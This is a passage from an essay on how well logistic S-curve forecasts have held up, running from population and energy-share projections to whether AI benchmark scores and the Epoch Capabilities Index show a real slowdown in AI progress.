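Here n is the number of readings, RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of constants. The curve with the lowest score is preferred. With 20 readings, each extra constant has to reduce RSS by about 10% to lower the score. The Bayesian information criterion replaces 2k with k·ln(n), which raises the required reduction to about 14%. A sum of two logistic curves has six constants instead of three, so it would have to reduce RSS by 26% on the first measure and 36% on the second.

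These formulas assume that the errors are independent, which is rarely true of yearly data. A good year for car sales tends to follow another good year, and successive figures for a patent stock overlap, which makes the problem worse. If 80% of each year's error carries over into the next, 30 yearly readings estimate an average only about as precisely as three independent ones. Franses cites a study of growth curves in which the carry-over was close to 100%. Analysts can include the carry-over in the model or fit yearly growth instead of the level, and either will usually widen the range of plausible ceilings.

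The most demanding check is an out-of-sample test, in which the analyst hides part of the data, fits the curve to the rest, and compares its forecast with the hidden part. The hidden part has to be the end of the series because, as Sandberg and colleagues point out, the data missing from a real forecast all lie in the future and are never a random selection. If the analyst removes random years from the middle instead, almost any smooth curve will fill the gaps, and the test will measure how well the curve describes the past, which logistic curves already do well.

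One such test isn't enough, since a single forecast can succeed by luck. The analyst should repeat it from several dates, including some before growth has visibly slowed, and choose the curve and the error scale without looking at the hidden years. Each forecast should also include a range and a confidence level. Modis observes that a margin of ±10% usually refers to 68% confidence, so about one outcome in three should fall outside it. If outcomes fall outside the range much more often than expected, the range is too narrow, however closely the curve fitted the earlier data.

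## How logistic forecasts have fared when tested by later data

Pearl and Reed's forecast of the US population has had one of the longest tests of any logistic curve. They fitted it to the censuses from 1790 to 1910. In 1940, Pearl and colleagues published its projections up to 2100, along with a new curve that also used the next three censuses. The table compares both curves, in millions, with census counts that exclude Alaska and Hawaii. It also includes a cruder forecast, which assumes that the population kept growing by 16 million a decade, as it had between 1900 and 1910.

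| Year | 1920 curve (ceiling 197) | 1940 curve (ceiling 184) | Straight line | Census count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 106.1 | 107.9 | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 120.1 | 123.9 | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 132.8 | 139.9 | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 155.9 | 150.7 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 171.9 | 178.5 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 187.8 | 202.1 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 235.8 | 279.6 |
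| 2020 | 190.3 | 178.8 | 267.7 | 329.3 |

The 1920 curve was 1.6% too high for 1920, 0.3% too low for 1930 and 3.7% too high for 1940. It was only 1.3% too low for 1950 but 11% too low for 1960. By 1970 the country's population had passed the curve's ceiling, and by 2020 the forecast was 42% too low.

The two good decades barely tested the ceiling, because a logistic curve is almost straight around its midpoint, which was 1914 for this curve. The ceiling only starts to matter once growth has slowed well below its peak, which the curve predicted would happen decades later. The straight line in the table, which has no ceiling, came within about 2% of the count in 1920 and 1% in 1930, and it was more accurate than the logistic from 1960 onwards.

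Refitting the curve made its forecast for 1950 worse. The new curve fit the 16 censuses up to 1940 more closely, with a typical error of 0.88 million people compared with 1.37 million for the old one. But its forecast for 1950 was 6.9 million too low, while the old curve's was only 2.0 million too low. Growth had been slow in the 1930s, and the new fit treated part of that slowdown as an approaching limit. Pearl and colleagues had been careful not to say which curve would forecast 1950 better.

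The slowdown had come mostly from the Depression, when American women were having a little over two children each on average. By the late 1950s they were having about 3.7. Congress also restricted immigration in the 1920s and reopened it in 1965. None of these changes depended on how full the country was, the only thing that slows growth in the equation. Pearl and Reed had allowed for a new curve if conditions changed substantially, but if a rise in the birth rate counts as such a change, a population forecast holds only as long as births do what the curve assumes.

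### Marchetti's energy forecasts

Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), made bolder forecasts using the Fisher–Pry substitution model, extended to several energy sources at once. In *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (1979), Marchetti and Nakicenovic called the logistic curve an "invariant" of energy systems and stressed how little political events had affected it.

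In the model, the logit of each source's market share rises linearly while the source is gaining ground and later falls linearly. In between, its share is whatever the other sources leave of the 100% total. With only a few constants, the model fit the market shares of wood, coal, oil and gas very well over more than a century. In *Society as a Learning System*, Marchetti (1980) thought that the equations allowed precise forecasts over at least 50 years without considering prices or resources.

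He expected coal to keep declining, oil's share to peak around 1980, and natural gas to take over and peak around 2040. He also expected nuclear power to saturate at about 60% of the market in 2090, and fusion to have about 1% in 2025 if it followed what he considered a sensible course.

Coal's share of the world's commercial energy stopped declining, and at about 27% in 2020 it was slightly higher than in 2000. Gas supplied about 24% in 2007, less than half the share forecasters had predicted in the early 1980s, and 25% in 2020. Marchetti's rate for nuclear power, from 1% of the market to 50% in a century, implies a share of about 7% in 2020 if it had 1% in 1975. Its actual share in 2020 was 4%, lower than in 2000, and fusion supplied no energy. Oil, at 31%, stayed closest to its predicted path.

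The Tyee (2013), a Canadian news site, concluded that Marchetti had proved only how wrong long-range forecasts could be. That is partly fair, but his rivals often did worse. Smil (2006), in *Energy at the Crossroads*, recalls that in 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast 1,200 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2000, but the country had 81.5 gigawatts that year. Smil argues that a new energy source needs many decades to reach even 15 to 20% of its market, because so much existing equipment has to be replaced. Marchetti's long time constants reflected this slowness, which most enthusiasts missed, but he wrongly assumed that slow changes would also be regular.

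### Rescuing the energy model

Devezas (2008) dated the break in the pattern to the mid-1980s, when the shares went flat. In *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, Modis (2024), one of the logistic curve's strongest supporters, sees deviations as early as the mid-1960s and calls Marchetti's picture "unquestionably no longer valid". He adds that the curve's supporters had generally expected the deviations to disappear soon, and that IIASA was still publishing the unchanged model in 2002.

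Modis then made the model fit again by treating coal and oil as a single competitor. Their combined share has declined along a fairly straight line on the logit scale since 1965, and he forecasts that by 2050 coal and oil together, natural gas, and renewables other than hydroelectricity will each have about 30%. He justifies the grouping on the grounds that coal and oil are the worst polluters. Devezas had instead grouped oil with gas, because companies extract and transport them in similar ways, but with that grouping the model fit only up to the mid-1970s.

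Both reasons are sensible, but six energy sources can form 15 different pairs, and an analyst could defend several of them. Modis says he looked for combinations that give straight lines, so the straightness of his lines is not evidence for the model. Coal and oil also tend to gain at each other's expense, and adding them together hides those swings. His forecast lines for nuclear power and for coal and oil use only data from 2012 to 2020.

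His forecast of total energy use is easier to check. He fitted a single logistic to consumption since 1860 and estimated that the world had covered 62% of the curve by 2020. He was 90% confident that the ceiling was within 14% of his estimate. He forecast 597 exajoules for 2022 and 620 for 2025, with an upper margin of less than 2%. The Energy Institute, which took over the statistics he used, counted 620 exajoules in 2023. That is about 2.5% above his curve for that year and outside his margin, though later revisions to the data may account for some of the gap. An early miss of this size is weak evidence about 2050, but it suggests that the margin was too narrow.

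Modis writes that breakthroughs in artificial intelligence, bioengineering or nanotechnology would not disturb most of these trajectories, because the data already include the early stages of such technologies. This limits the explanations he could offer if the forecasts fail.

### Waves of invention

Marchetti believed that invention itself followed logistic curves. The German economist Gerhard Mensch had compiled a list of basic innovations, those that start a new industry, with the date of the invention behind each. Marchetti divided Mensch's list into three waves and fitted a logistic curve to the running total in each.

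| | First wave | Second wave | Third wave | Fourth wave (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of innovations | 1828 | 1880 | 1937 | 1992 |
| Years from 10% to 90% of innovations | 47 | 33 | 23 | 16 |
| Midpoint of inventions | 1775 | 1833 | 1905 | 1968 |

The midpoints of the innovation waves were about 55 years apart, and each wave was shorter than the one before by a factor of about 1.4. Marchetti extended both patterns and calculated that 80% of the next wave's innovations would arrive between 1984 and 2000. He guessed that about 100 new industries would appear by the end of the century.

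One of his related forecasts was correct. He noticed that energy prices had risen sharply near the middle of each cycle, which he placed halfway between the midpoints of invention and innovation, and concluded that the high oil price of 1980 would soon fall sharply. It fell by more than half over the next six years. He was much less accurate about the particular technologies he thought likely. Neither liquid-hydrogen aircraft nor synthetic fuels made with nuclear energy had become an industry by 2000, and neither has since.

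Marchetti's predicted wave of innovations is nearly impossible to check, because he said that nobody could know which innovations it would contain. Almost any decade has innovations that could be listed as evidence of a wave. For the 1990s, the list could include the World Wide Web and the lithium-ion battery, which both reached the public in 1991.

The historical pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks. Three waves provide only two gaps between midpoints and two ratios between lengths, so the pattern is quite possibly a coincidence. The dates also depend partly on judgement. Mensch dated the locomotive to 1824, when George Stephenson started building a locomotive factory, though William Hedley had put a locomotive on rails in 1813. Using the earlier date would move this innovation by 11 years, almost a quarter of the length of the first wave. As with patents, a running total can look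 like an S-curve whatever the cause.

### Shocks that displace a curve

The American physicist Elliott Montroll gave the logistic curve its most precise defence against awkward data in 1978. He noticed that deviations often follow wars, strikes and financial panics, and argued that after a few years the effect of such an event looks like one sudden push, after which growth resumes its normal course. For one technology replacing another, his idea can take this form:

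d/dt ln[f/(1 − f)] = b + a·δ(t − τ)

Here f is the new technology's share and b is its normal speed, as in the Fisher–Pry model. The event happens at time τ and has strength a. The symbol δ stands for a spike with no width and an area of one, so the logit jumps by a at time τ and then continues at the old slope.

Suppose a new technology has 30% of its market, b is 0.1 a year, and a war raises the logit of its share by 0.5. The share jumps to 41%, which it would otherwise have reached five years later, and then stays five years ahead of the old curve. An analyst can estimate this increase in the logit by fitting parallel lines to the logits before and after the war and measuring the vertical distance between them.

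Marchetti instead wrote of an "elastic reabsorption" of disturbances, in which the system makes up for lost time and returns to its original curve. He thought the efficiency of British ironmaking had done this after a war. In Montroll's account, the displacement is permanent. Data from the decades after a shock could distinguish between the two claims, but an analyst who accepts whichever one happens to fit is not testing either.

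Either version becomes untestable if the analyst can choose the events after seeing the curve. Most decades contain a war, a major strike or a financial crisis somewhere, so there is nearly always one close to a bend in the data. In a fair test, the analyst would list the qualifying events before looking at the curve, check that similar events elsewhere caused similar jumps, and set a deadline for growth to resume its old slope. The energy shares miss any reasonable deadline. The oil crisis of 1973 might explain a jump, but not why coal's share had still not resumed its old decline 40 years later.

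Montroll's defence also cannot account for growth past a curve's ceiling. However large the push, the share stays between 0 and 100%, and if the same method is applied to a quantity with ceiling K, that quantity stays below K. Wars and crises therefore could not reconcile Pearl and Reed's curve with an American population above 197 million, which would require a new ceiling.

### Adding more curves

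Many forecasters deal with a broken ceiling by adding another curve, which turns Hart's idea of successive surges into something a computer can fit. With two logistic curves, the formula is

y = K₁/(1 + e^(−r₁(t − t₁))) + K₂/(1 + e^(−r₂(t − t₂)))

where each curve has its own ceiling, growth rate and midpoint. Perrin Meyer and Jason Ausubel, who worked at Rockefeller University in New York, developed a general method for this in the 1990s and built it into a program called Loglet Lab.

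The analyst decides how many curves to use and gives the program rough starting values. The program then adjusts all the constants together until it can't reduce the squared errors any further. To examine one curve, the analyst subtracts the others from the data, divides what is left by that curve's ceiling, and checks whether the logit of the result is a straight line. If the remaining errors show a pattern, the analyst can try adding another curve.

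This is a good way to describe history, but the straight lines are weaker evidence than they appear. Each line depends on subtracting other curves, which the program fits so that the sum of all the curves matches the data. A poor division between two curves can therefore still produce two neat lines.

Meyer and Ausubel also tried letting the ceiling itself rise along a logistic curve:

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K(t))

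"Carrying Capacity: A Model with Logistically Varying Limits" (Meyer and Ausubel, 1999) uses a logistic equation in which the limit to growth, K(t), itself rises over time. The paper applies the equation to the historical populations of England and Japan, where industry and better farming had allowed more people to live on the same land. The equation is easier to justify than a sum of two logistic curves because it gives a reason for the second period of growth. However, a forecaster still has to know where K(t) will stop rising.

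Adding another logistic curve never worsens the best possible fit to past data, but it can worsen the forecast. In the table below, a first curve with a ceiling of 100 is nearly complete by year 20, and a second has just begun. The two columns differ only in the second curve's ceiling and midpoint. Its growth rate is 0.5 a year in both.

| Year | Total if second ceiling is 50 | Total if second ceiling is 500 |
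|---|---|---|
| 18 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| 20 | 100.8 | 100.8 |
| 22 | 103.5 | 103.7 |
| 24 | 109.0 | 110.5 |
| 30 | 141 | 252 |
| 40 | 150 | 592 |

The totals differ by about 0.2% in year 22, but by year 40 one is almost four times the other. The second curve's ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, just as the first's was, and the long, well-measured history of the first curve doesn't make it easier. A third curve that hasn't started yet wouldn't show up in the data, so a forecast based on a sum of logistics depends on the assumption that no further curve is coming.

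In his energy forecast, Modis could see two or three smaller logistics in the total, but he fitted one because he thought it would be more reliable over the long term. He seems to accept a somewhat less accurate fit to the past in exchange, though the forecast still depends on the assumption about future curves.

### Limits on technical performance

Richard Foster, a director at the consulting firm McKinsey, made the S-curve popular with managers in his 1986 book *Innovation*. He argued that every technology has a limit, and that as engineers approach it, each extra dollar buys less improvement. A newcomer can then win with a different technology whose limit is higher. One of his examples was the cord that reinforces tyres, where rayon replaced cotton, nylon replaced rayon, and polyester replaced nylon. Companies that had mastered the old material tended to keep investing in it for too long.

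Foster's curve plots performance against effort rather than time. If a company cuts its research budget, performance plotted against time may flatten even when the technology is far from its limit. Outsiders rarely know how much effort companies make, so most published S-curves use time.

The petrol engine matured early. Smil estimates that more than 80% of the improvement in its performance between 1885 and 2006 had happened by 1910. But nothing replaced it in cars for another century. A technology can level off before a successor is ready, and the shape of its curve doesn't indicate when one will arrive.

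Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School tested Foster's argument in two 1992 articles, using detailed records of computer disk drives from the 1970s and 1980s. Companies had long made the heads that read and write data from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic. Many engineers thought ferrite was close to its limit and thin metal films would have to replace it. IBM moved to thin films early, while Hitachi and Fujitsu kept refining ferrite and reached data densities well beyond those at which others had abandoned it. The supposed limit of ferrite thus depended partly on how hard a company worked to improve it, and companies that switched early gained no clear advantage.

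Christensen found a different problem with whole drives. Makers of large computers wanted as much capacity as possible, and each new generation of smaller drives held less than the existing ones. The small drives sold first to makers of minicomputers and desktop computers, who cared about size, and then improved until they could take over the older market as well. A chart of capacity would have given the established companies little warning, because it left out size, which the first customers were paying for.

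These were still case studies, and people tend to choose cases where one technology replaced another. To avoid this, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis followed 14 technologies in lighting, computer displays, printers and data storage for their 2005 study, *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*. They defined each technology by the scientific principle it used rather than by how its performance developed, because including an S-shaped rise in the definition would make the theory true automatically. For each technology, they recorded the best performance available each year, using measures such as light produced per unit of electricity.

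Little evidence supported a single S-curve. Performance usually stayed flat for years, jumped, and went flat again. Some pairs of rival technologies crossed in performance several times and others never did, so the new one did not reliably start below the old one and overtake it just once. A manager who took the first plateau as a technology's limit would often have abandoned the technology just before a large improvement.

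Some of the flatness probably comes from how they measured performance. The best product on sale improves only when a company launches a better one, so even steady progress in the laboratory would look like a staircase. This would explain short flat stretches better than long ones. One could also describe the staircase as a series of small S-curves, but managers could then no longer follow Foster's practical advice, because a flat stretch would no longer be a sign that the limit is near.

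### Whether the whole must also level off

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off, but thinks that their combined progress need not. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he divides the history of computing since about 1900 into five stages: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. As each approached its limit, demand for computing encouraged people to develop the next. The amount of computing that $1,000 could buy kept growing exponentially through all five, and he argues that the doubling time shortened from about three years at the start of the twentieth century to about one year at the end.

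Modis replied in several articles, starting with *The Singularity Myth* in 2006. He argued that no exponential growth in nature continues forever, and that a series of S-curves eventually forms one large S-curve with its own ceiling. In his view, Kurzweil had mistaken the lower half of the large curve for an exponential. Modis has since argued that the complexity of society may already be close to its peak.

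When logistic curves are stacked, the growth of the total depends on how large each new curve is. Suppose new curves begin at regular intervals and the first adds 100 units. The table shows the total after each curve is complete.

| Curves completed | Each adds twice as much as the last | Each adds the same amount | Each adds half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 300 | 200 | 150 |
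| 3 | 700 | 300 | 175 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 400 | 188 |
| 5 | 3,100 | 500 | 194 |

The total grows roughly exponentially in the left-hand column, as Kurzweil expects, and approaches a ceiling of 200 in the right-hand column, as Modis expects. The curves could also double for a long time and then start to shrink, in which case the total would look like Kurzweil's exponential before levelling off into Modis's large S-curve.

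Modis is almost certainly right about the very long run, since any physical quantity that depends on matter and energy must eventually stop growing. But we can't infer from this when growth will stop or at what level. Kurzweil can accept that there is a limit and still be right about the next 50 years, the period most people are arguing about.

Testing the two views against each other would require measuring the same quantity across several changes of technology, with the rules for what counts as a new stage fixed beforehand. A percentage growth rate that kept falling from one complete stage to the next would support Modis, while a steady or rising rate would support Kurzweil. A slowdown within one stage would support neither, since both expect it. An independent estimate of the physical limit would also help by showing how many more doublings are possible.

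Computing power per dollar is a much better choice for such a test than historical milestones, which both men have used. People may not yet recognise the important recent milestones, a problem Gilfillan met with his lists of inventions. Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy about 10 million billion calculations a second by around 2020. A leading graphics card that year cost $700 and performed about 30,000 billion at standard precision. Per dollar, that is more than 200 times below his prediction, though the gap narrows if lower-precision arithmetic counts. This is evidence against ever-shorter doubling times, but it doesn't show that growth as a whole is levelling off, because steady exponential growth at a slower rate would also have missed the target.

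## Why AI benchmark scores level off

Computing power per dollar has no known ceiling, but benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so the scores of improving AI systems must eventually flatten. People disagree about whether this flattening is evidence that the systems themselves are improving more slowly.

The March 2026 blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* treats the logistic shape of benchmark scores as evidence that AI is improving more slowly. It examines four charts on which Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, had fitted exponential curves to percentage scores. One chart showed how often AI beat human experts, and its fitted curve was due to pass 100% within about six weeks. The post is right that an exponential curve can't describe such a score for long. But the logistic shape doesn't show that AI is improving more slowly, because a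 score can follow a logistic curve while the ability behind it rises at a constant rate.

### How steady progress produces an S-curve

Suppose that every problem on a test has the same difficulty, D, and that a system with ability C solves each problem with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D)))

A system whose ability equals the difficulty solves half the problems. The logit of p is C − D, so ability and difficulty are both in logits. If ability rises by r logits a year and reaches D at time t0, then C − D = r(t − t0), and the expected score is

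p = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

The benchmark score follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, even though ability has no ceiling in this model. Raising the score from 5% to 95% requires ability to increase by ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.05/0.95), or 5.9 logits. At 5 logits a year, that takes about 14 months.

The table shows a test on which scores approach the maximum at this speed. The last column is for a test on which a tenth of the problems are 8 logits harder than the rest.

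| Month | Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Score, equal problems (%) | Gain over three months (points) | Score with a tenth much harder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.75 | 2.3 | – | 2.1 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 6 | −1.25 | 22.3 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| 9 | 0 | 50.0 | 27.7 | 45.0 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 77.7 | 27.7 | 70.0 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 92.4 | 14.7 | 83.2 |
| 18 | 3.75 | 97.7 | 5.3 | 88.1 |
| 21 | 5 | 99.3 | 1.6 | 89.9 |
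| 24 | 6.25 | 99.8 | 0.5 | 91.3 |
| 27 | 7.5 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 93.7 |
| 30 | 8.75 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 96.8 |

Ability rises by 2.5 logits between months 6 and 12, and again between months 15 and 21. The score on the test of equally hard problems rises by 55 points in the first period but only 7 in the second, because few unsolved problems are left.

Real tests mix easy and hard problems. If the difficulties are spread evenly over a wide range, the score rises in nearly a straight line most of the way. A small group of very hard problems can make the score nearly level off before it reaches its true limit. In the last column, the score almost stops rising near 90% around month 21, and an analyst who fitted a logistic curve at that point would probably have taken 90% as the limit. Growth picks up again as the system begins to solve the hard problems.

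Percentage scores can flatten even while ability rises steadily, so anyone claiming a slowdown needs other evidence. This doesn't show that ability is in fact rising steadily. One simple check is to convert the scores to logits and see whether their growth is slowing too.

### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, and its hardest part, Tier 4, is research-level. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 opened in July 2025. By January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of 48 problems, as the news site The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* (2026). In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the problem set with a corrected version containing 43 Tier 4 problems. *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026), also from The Decoder, gives the first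 scores on the corrected version.

| Date of score | System | Problem set | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | Original | about 5% | −2.9 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% | −0.8 |
| May 2026 | Best so far | Original | 48% | −0.1 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Corrected | about 75% | 1.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% | 2.0 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% | 3.7 |

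The rise from 48% to 75% between May and June is hard to interpret because the problem set also changed. GPT-5.5 had been available since April, so part of the rise probably came from the corrections rather than from better systems.

The three scores on the corrected set are comparable. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The score rose by about 8 percentage points a month between the first two releases and by 3.4 a month between the last two. In logits, it rose by about 0.6 a month in both periods, or 7 a year, although progress seems to have slowed by more than half on a chart of percentages.

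That steadiness is weak evidence because GPT-6 Astra missed only one of the 43 problems. If it had missed two, the later rate would have been about 4 logits a year, and a perfect score would have had an infinite logit. A test that models have nearly solved can't measure progress precisely on any scale. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

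ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a system can work out the rule behind a coloured-grid puzzle from a few examples. The best score rose from 3% in May 2025 to 95% in September 2026, a gain of 6.4 logits in 16 months, or almost 5 a year. The 95% score comes from the developer's own results table for GPT-6 Astra, so it is weaker evidence than an independent test.

The software around a model, called a harness, can also change its score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports 99.9% on the next test in the series, ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, got 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's tools for managing the model's working memory, but about 63% with its standard harness. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the Italian company noze's blog, notes the same gap. A chart that switched harnesses would show a jump of about 37 points without any change in the model.

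When AI models approach the top score on a test, test-makers write a harder one. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* (2026) describes this pattern in mathematics. Around 2021, an OpenAI model scored 55% on school arithmetic problems, compared with 60% for a group of children aged 9 to 12. By 2023, the company's best model passed that test easily and scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. By October 2026, an OpenAI model had solved several hundred open problems. Scores on each of these tests could follow an S-curve even if progress never paused between them. The successive curves look like Hart's surges in travel speed, but here a new curve may begin only because somebody wrote a new test.

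The maximum achievable score is less certain for the latest of these tests. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) introduces 68 math problems that were unsolved as of August 2026. AI systems have to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. Nobody knows how many of the problems can be solved within that budget, so a plateau at 40 could mean that AI had stopped improving or that the other 28 were out of reach.

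### Faulty problems and leaked answers

On many tests, the highest achievable score is below 100% because some problems are flawed. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from real software projects, each with automatic tests that check the solution. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that AI models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If a model could never pass those tests by solving the task properly, its score would level off at about 84%. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of another benchmark, FrontierMath, addressed errors in 42% of its problems.

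A test can also have a floor above zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone earns about 25%. Epoch AI corrected one of its measures for both limits with the formula

adjusted score = (raw score − guessing score) / (highest possible score − guessing score)

setting any negative result to zero. Suppose that guessing earns 25% and faulty problems limit the score to 90%. A raw score of 85% then becomes 60/65, or 92%. Without the correction, an analyst would also see a slowdown that isn't there, since the logit of the raw score could never rise above 2.2 however able the system became.

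Leaked answers distort the curve in the opposite direction, because a model that has seen a problem and its solution during training can score well without being able to solve similar problems. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench tasks. A model that remembers the official solution may also pass a faulty test that rejects every other correct answer, so a score above 84% could reflect memory rather than skill. noze gives a possible example from computer security, where GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one benchmark but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Leaked answers could explain the gap, but the new version may also be harder. Scores from older models on both versions would help separate the two explanations.

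Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for broader signs that companies were training for particular tests. Among benchmarks from 2024 onwards, they compared those on which AI companies had published results with the rest. Models appeared more capable on the first group, by the equivalent of two or three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, so the result was not statistically significant. Publishing a result is also a crude sign of having trained for a test, and comparing averages could miss serious leaks in a few benchmarks.

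### Joining many tests into one scale

To follow progress beyond the point where one test fills up, researchers need to connect it to harder ones. Ho and colleagues did this with a version of the formula used above:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Each model has one ability, C, and each benchmark has its own difficulty, D, and slope, α. If a benchmark has a wide mix of easy and hard problems, its score rises slowly as ability grows, so its α is low.

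The method depends on models that have taken more than one test. Suppose α is 1 on two tests, and a model scores 88% on the first and 12% on the second. Its ability is 2 units above the first test's difficulty and 2 units below the second's, so the second test is 4 units harder. If another model scores 50% on the second test, it is 2 units more capable than the first model. The formula predicts that it would score about 98% on the first test, even if it has never taken that test.

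Ho and colleagues applied this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if the same number is added to every ability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and every slope is halved. To fix the scale, they gave one older benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

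A single index can't describe everything a model does. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified but worse on a test of recognising places from pictures. The index could therefore keep rising even if progress had stopped in some fields.

The method also works less well at the top of the scale. Ho and colleagues think it tends to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score close to zero on them. If a model solved every problem on every test, its scores would not show how high its ability was. The fitting method penalizes extreme values, which would keep the estimate of that ability finite. If the index flattened at that point, it might be only because researchers had run out of hard tests.

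### The index since 2023

The ECI shows no slowdown up to September 2026. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Its later analysis, using data from 1 September 2026, puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models came out. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Both analyses found that progress got faster, although they divide the data differently.

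The rate has been steady since then. From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the record rose by 13.4 points, or 14.8 points a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 12.5 points, or 14.9 points a year.

A short pause can easily look like a plateau, as in the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no model in the data had beaten it by 1 September, when the trend line had risen to about 165. Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, a score of 167, slightly above the trend. Individual scores are also uncertain enough that a slowdown of a few months could easily go unnoticed. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, equivalent to more than five months of progress at the recent rate.

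Two years of steady growth do not rule out a ceiling, because a logistic curve is nearly straight around its midpoint. In its search for acceleration, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a definite date. None of them levels off towards a ceiling, so the comparison doesn't show whether an S-curve would fit better or worse.

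Epoch AI also warns that the three measures on which it found acceleration mostly concern programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes it easier to train AI models for them. Progress may not have sped up as much in work where it is harder to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### The choice of scale

A deeper objection to all these charts is that a curve's shape depends on the scale. The table shows the same five systems on three scales.

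| Year | Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Score on the test (%) | Correct answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −2 | 11.9 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 88.1 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 98.2 | 54.6 |

The logits rise in a straight line, the score follows an S-curve, and the ratio of correct to wrong answers grows exponentially. All three columns contain the same information and put the systems in the same order. If "saturation" means slowing growth, the score has begun to saturate by year 4, while the ratio's growth is still accelerating.

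The ECI has the same problem, because the same progress can appear linear on one measure and exponential on another. Ho and colleagues found that the length of task an AI system can complete rises roughly exponentially with their ability score. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year, their estimate for the best models, therefore corresponds to tasks getting 7.6 times longer every year. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) similarly leave open whether continued exponential growth in computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, will produce linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or something in between.

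One could reply that the index is less arbitrary than these examples suggest. Ho and colleagues calculated the abilities without using dates, yet the abilities of the best models rose roughly in a straight line over time. The line Epoch AI fitted to models released up to June 2026 also predicted GPT-6 Astra's score in September to within two points. A scale on which progress follows a simple and predictable path is useful, whatever its units mean.

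However, the distances between models on the scale still depend partly on the formula. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped relationship between ability and score with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the new version predicted unseen scores about as well, so the data can't show which formula is right. The distances also depend on which tests are included. If researchers add many tests in fields where recent models are especially strong, those models will move up the scale faster.

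It is better to measure progress on a scale whose units matter for some practical purpose. A company that has to correct every mistake by hand can count mistakes. If a system's success rate rises from 98% to 99%, the company has half as many mistakes to correct, although the score has gone up by only one point. For a company that pays per completed task, the improved system is worth only about 1% more. Progress can therefore be slowing for one company's purposes but not for the other's.

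Whether AI has stopped improving doesn't depend on the scale used to measure it. If new systems stopped doing better than old ones, every scale would show a flat line, because stretching or compressing a flat line leaves it flat. But a claim that AI progress is slowing down, or has passed its inflection point, is only true or false on a particular scale. On FrontierMath Tier 4, AI had not stopped improving by September 2026, since GPT-6 Astra solved a problem that no earlier system had solved.

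## Whether the length of tasks AI can do is levelling off

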